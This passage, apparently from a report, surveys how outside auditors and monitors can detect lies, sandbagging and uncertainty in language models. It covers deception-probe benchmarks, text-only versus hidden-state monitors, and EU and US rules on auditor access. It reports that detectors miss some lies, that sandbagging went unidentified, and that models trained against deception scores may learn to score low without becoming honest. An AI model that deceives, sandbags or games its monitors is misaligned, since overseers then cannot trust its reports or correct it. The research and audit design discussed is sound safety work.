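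Later tests have been less favorable. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) contains more than 72,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. Existing black-box and white-box detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model had lied. Access to internals should matter most in these cases, because a monitor that reads only text has no evidence of the lie.

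To measure how much internal access adds, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared a monitor that reads only the text with one that also receives a probe's score for each token. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, they describe the improvement as weak but encouraging. A probe's high AUROC can therefore overstate the benefit of internal access, since a capable model reading the transcript may catch many of the same lies.

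In a 2025 UK AI Security Institute study, neither black-box nor white-box methods reliably identified the models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

All of these tests are also limited by a problem that Smith and colleagues raised. Researchers have few examples they can confidently label as deceptive, and most come from models instructed or trained to deceive. A model that deceives without being instructed or trained to might represent deception differently, and researchers can't measure how well a probe would work on such a model until they find one.

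Black-box uncertainty metrics, white-box uncertainty metrics and token probabilities cannot replace deception probes, because they measure uncertainty rather than deception. A more useful black-box alternative is a second model that reads the full transcript and checks the claims in it against logs, files and test results. This monitor can catch even a confident lie about a failed test, but not a lie about something it cannot check.

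### Auditing a model from outside

An auditor judges a whole model rather than single answers, and usually has to report possible failures as well as observed ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more access for this than sending prompts and reading replies.

Part of their argument is that an auditor with only text access can search for failures by trying many prompts, but finding none rules them out only for the prompts tried. With the weights, the auditor can compute how small changes to the input would alter the output, and so find inputs that cause harmful outputs much more efficiently. Access to hidden states also lets the auditor study parts of the system separately and look for knowledge that the model does not reveal in its answers.

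Another test is to fine-tune the model. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them, and a small amount of further training can bring it out. This matters if someone might steal the weights or modify the model after release. No uncertainty metric can replace this test, because a model that has the knowledge may still refuse consistently.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about the training data, methods, internal evaluations and deployment. An auditor could use it to check whether the training data included a benchmark's questions. If it did, the model's accuracy and confidence on that benchmark would be misleading.

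There are three main objections to white-box access. The most serious is security, since every additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers can recover part of a model even from log probabilities. A related concern is secrecy, because internals reveal design choices that competitors would like to know. Finally, white-box audits cost more because they need specialists, computing power and engineers to connect the auditor's tools to the provider's software.

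These objections apply most strongly to giving auditors a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues respond that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risks. For example, an auditor could work at the provider's offices or run tests through an interface that never releases the weights. These safeguards do not remove the cost, and they leave the auditor partly dependent on the company being audited.

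The case for full access is weaker for uncertainty metrics than for audits in general. An auditor can use text alone to measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Hidden states would help most with misconceptions and concealed knowledge, but an auditor does not need them to find that a model is confidently wrong on questions with known answers.

### Scores from the provider and supervised access

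An auditor can get some of the benefits of white-box metrics without receiving the internals. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Uncertainty metrics available | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Text-only, plus token probabilities if the API returns them | The tested model is the deployed one |
| Score computed by the provider | Those the provider offers | The provider computes the score as described |
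| Auditor's code on the provider's machines | Any | The machines run the deployed model |
| Copy of the weights | Any | The weights match the deployed model |

A provider could compute an average log probability, an attention-based score such as RAUQ, or a probe's estimate, and return it as a single number with each answer, which would reveal far less about the model than log probabilities for every token. The provider could also draw the extra samples for semantic entropy before applying a watermark, so the watermark could not make the samples agree. Customers could then use the score in their own monitors without sending several requests.

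Providers already run probes for other purposes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed probes for detecting misuse in Gemini. They found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, and that combining a probe with a language model that classifies the text gave the best accuracy with little compute. A provider can therefore compute scores from hidden states for a large commercial model, but may choose not to share them with outsiders.

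An auditor can check such a score without knowing how the provider computes it. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of about 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful score from a useless one. The auditor could repeat the test with new questions to see whether an update had weakened the score. The provider might recognize the auditor's questions and treat them differently, so the auditor should mix them with ordinary traffic.

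This check works for factual errors, where someone knows the right answers, but much less well for deception scores, because the auditor has few confirmed examples of deception to test them on. If a provider rewards a model during training for low uncertainty or a low deception score, the model may learn to score low without becoming more accurate or honest. An auditor would need to ask how the model was trained, because that can't be determined from any score.

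Running the auditor's own code on the provider's machines solves more of these problems. The auditor chooses the metrics, and only the results leave those machines. Several auditors could use the same secure system, which would spread the cost. This setup would also allow a fair comparison of black-box and white-box metrics on the strongest closed models.

### What access current rules give

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more access to general-purpose models than ordinary users have. The Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This power covers investigations of particular models and does not entitle every outside auditor to see their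 internals.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) generally agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models with systemic risk. This includes the most capable released version, its reasoning text where available, which most paying customers can't see in full, and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. But a company can provide this access through an API, so an evaluator might still lack the hidden states needed to run a probe.

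In the United States, the commitments are newer and less specific. Reuters reported in December 2026 ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor") that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

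A company can hire an auditor without settling what the auditor may examine. An auditor who reviews only documents and internal controls could not test any uncertainty metric. One with ordinary API access could run the text-only metrics, and one with supervised access to the model could also run probes. The companies and their auditors could specify this access in their contracts even if the standards do not.
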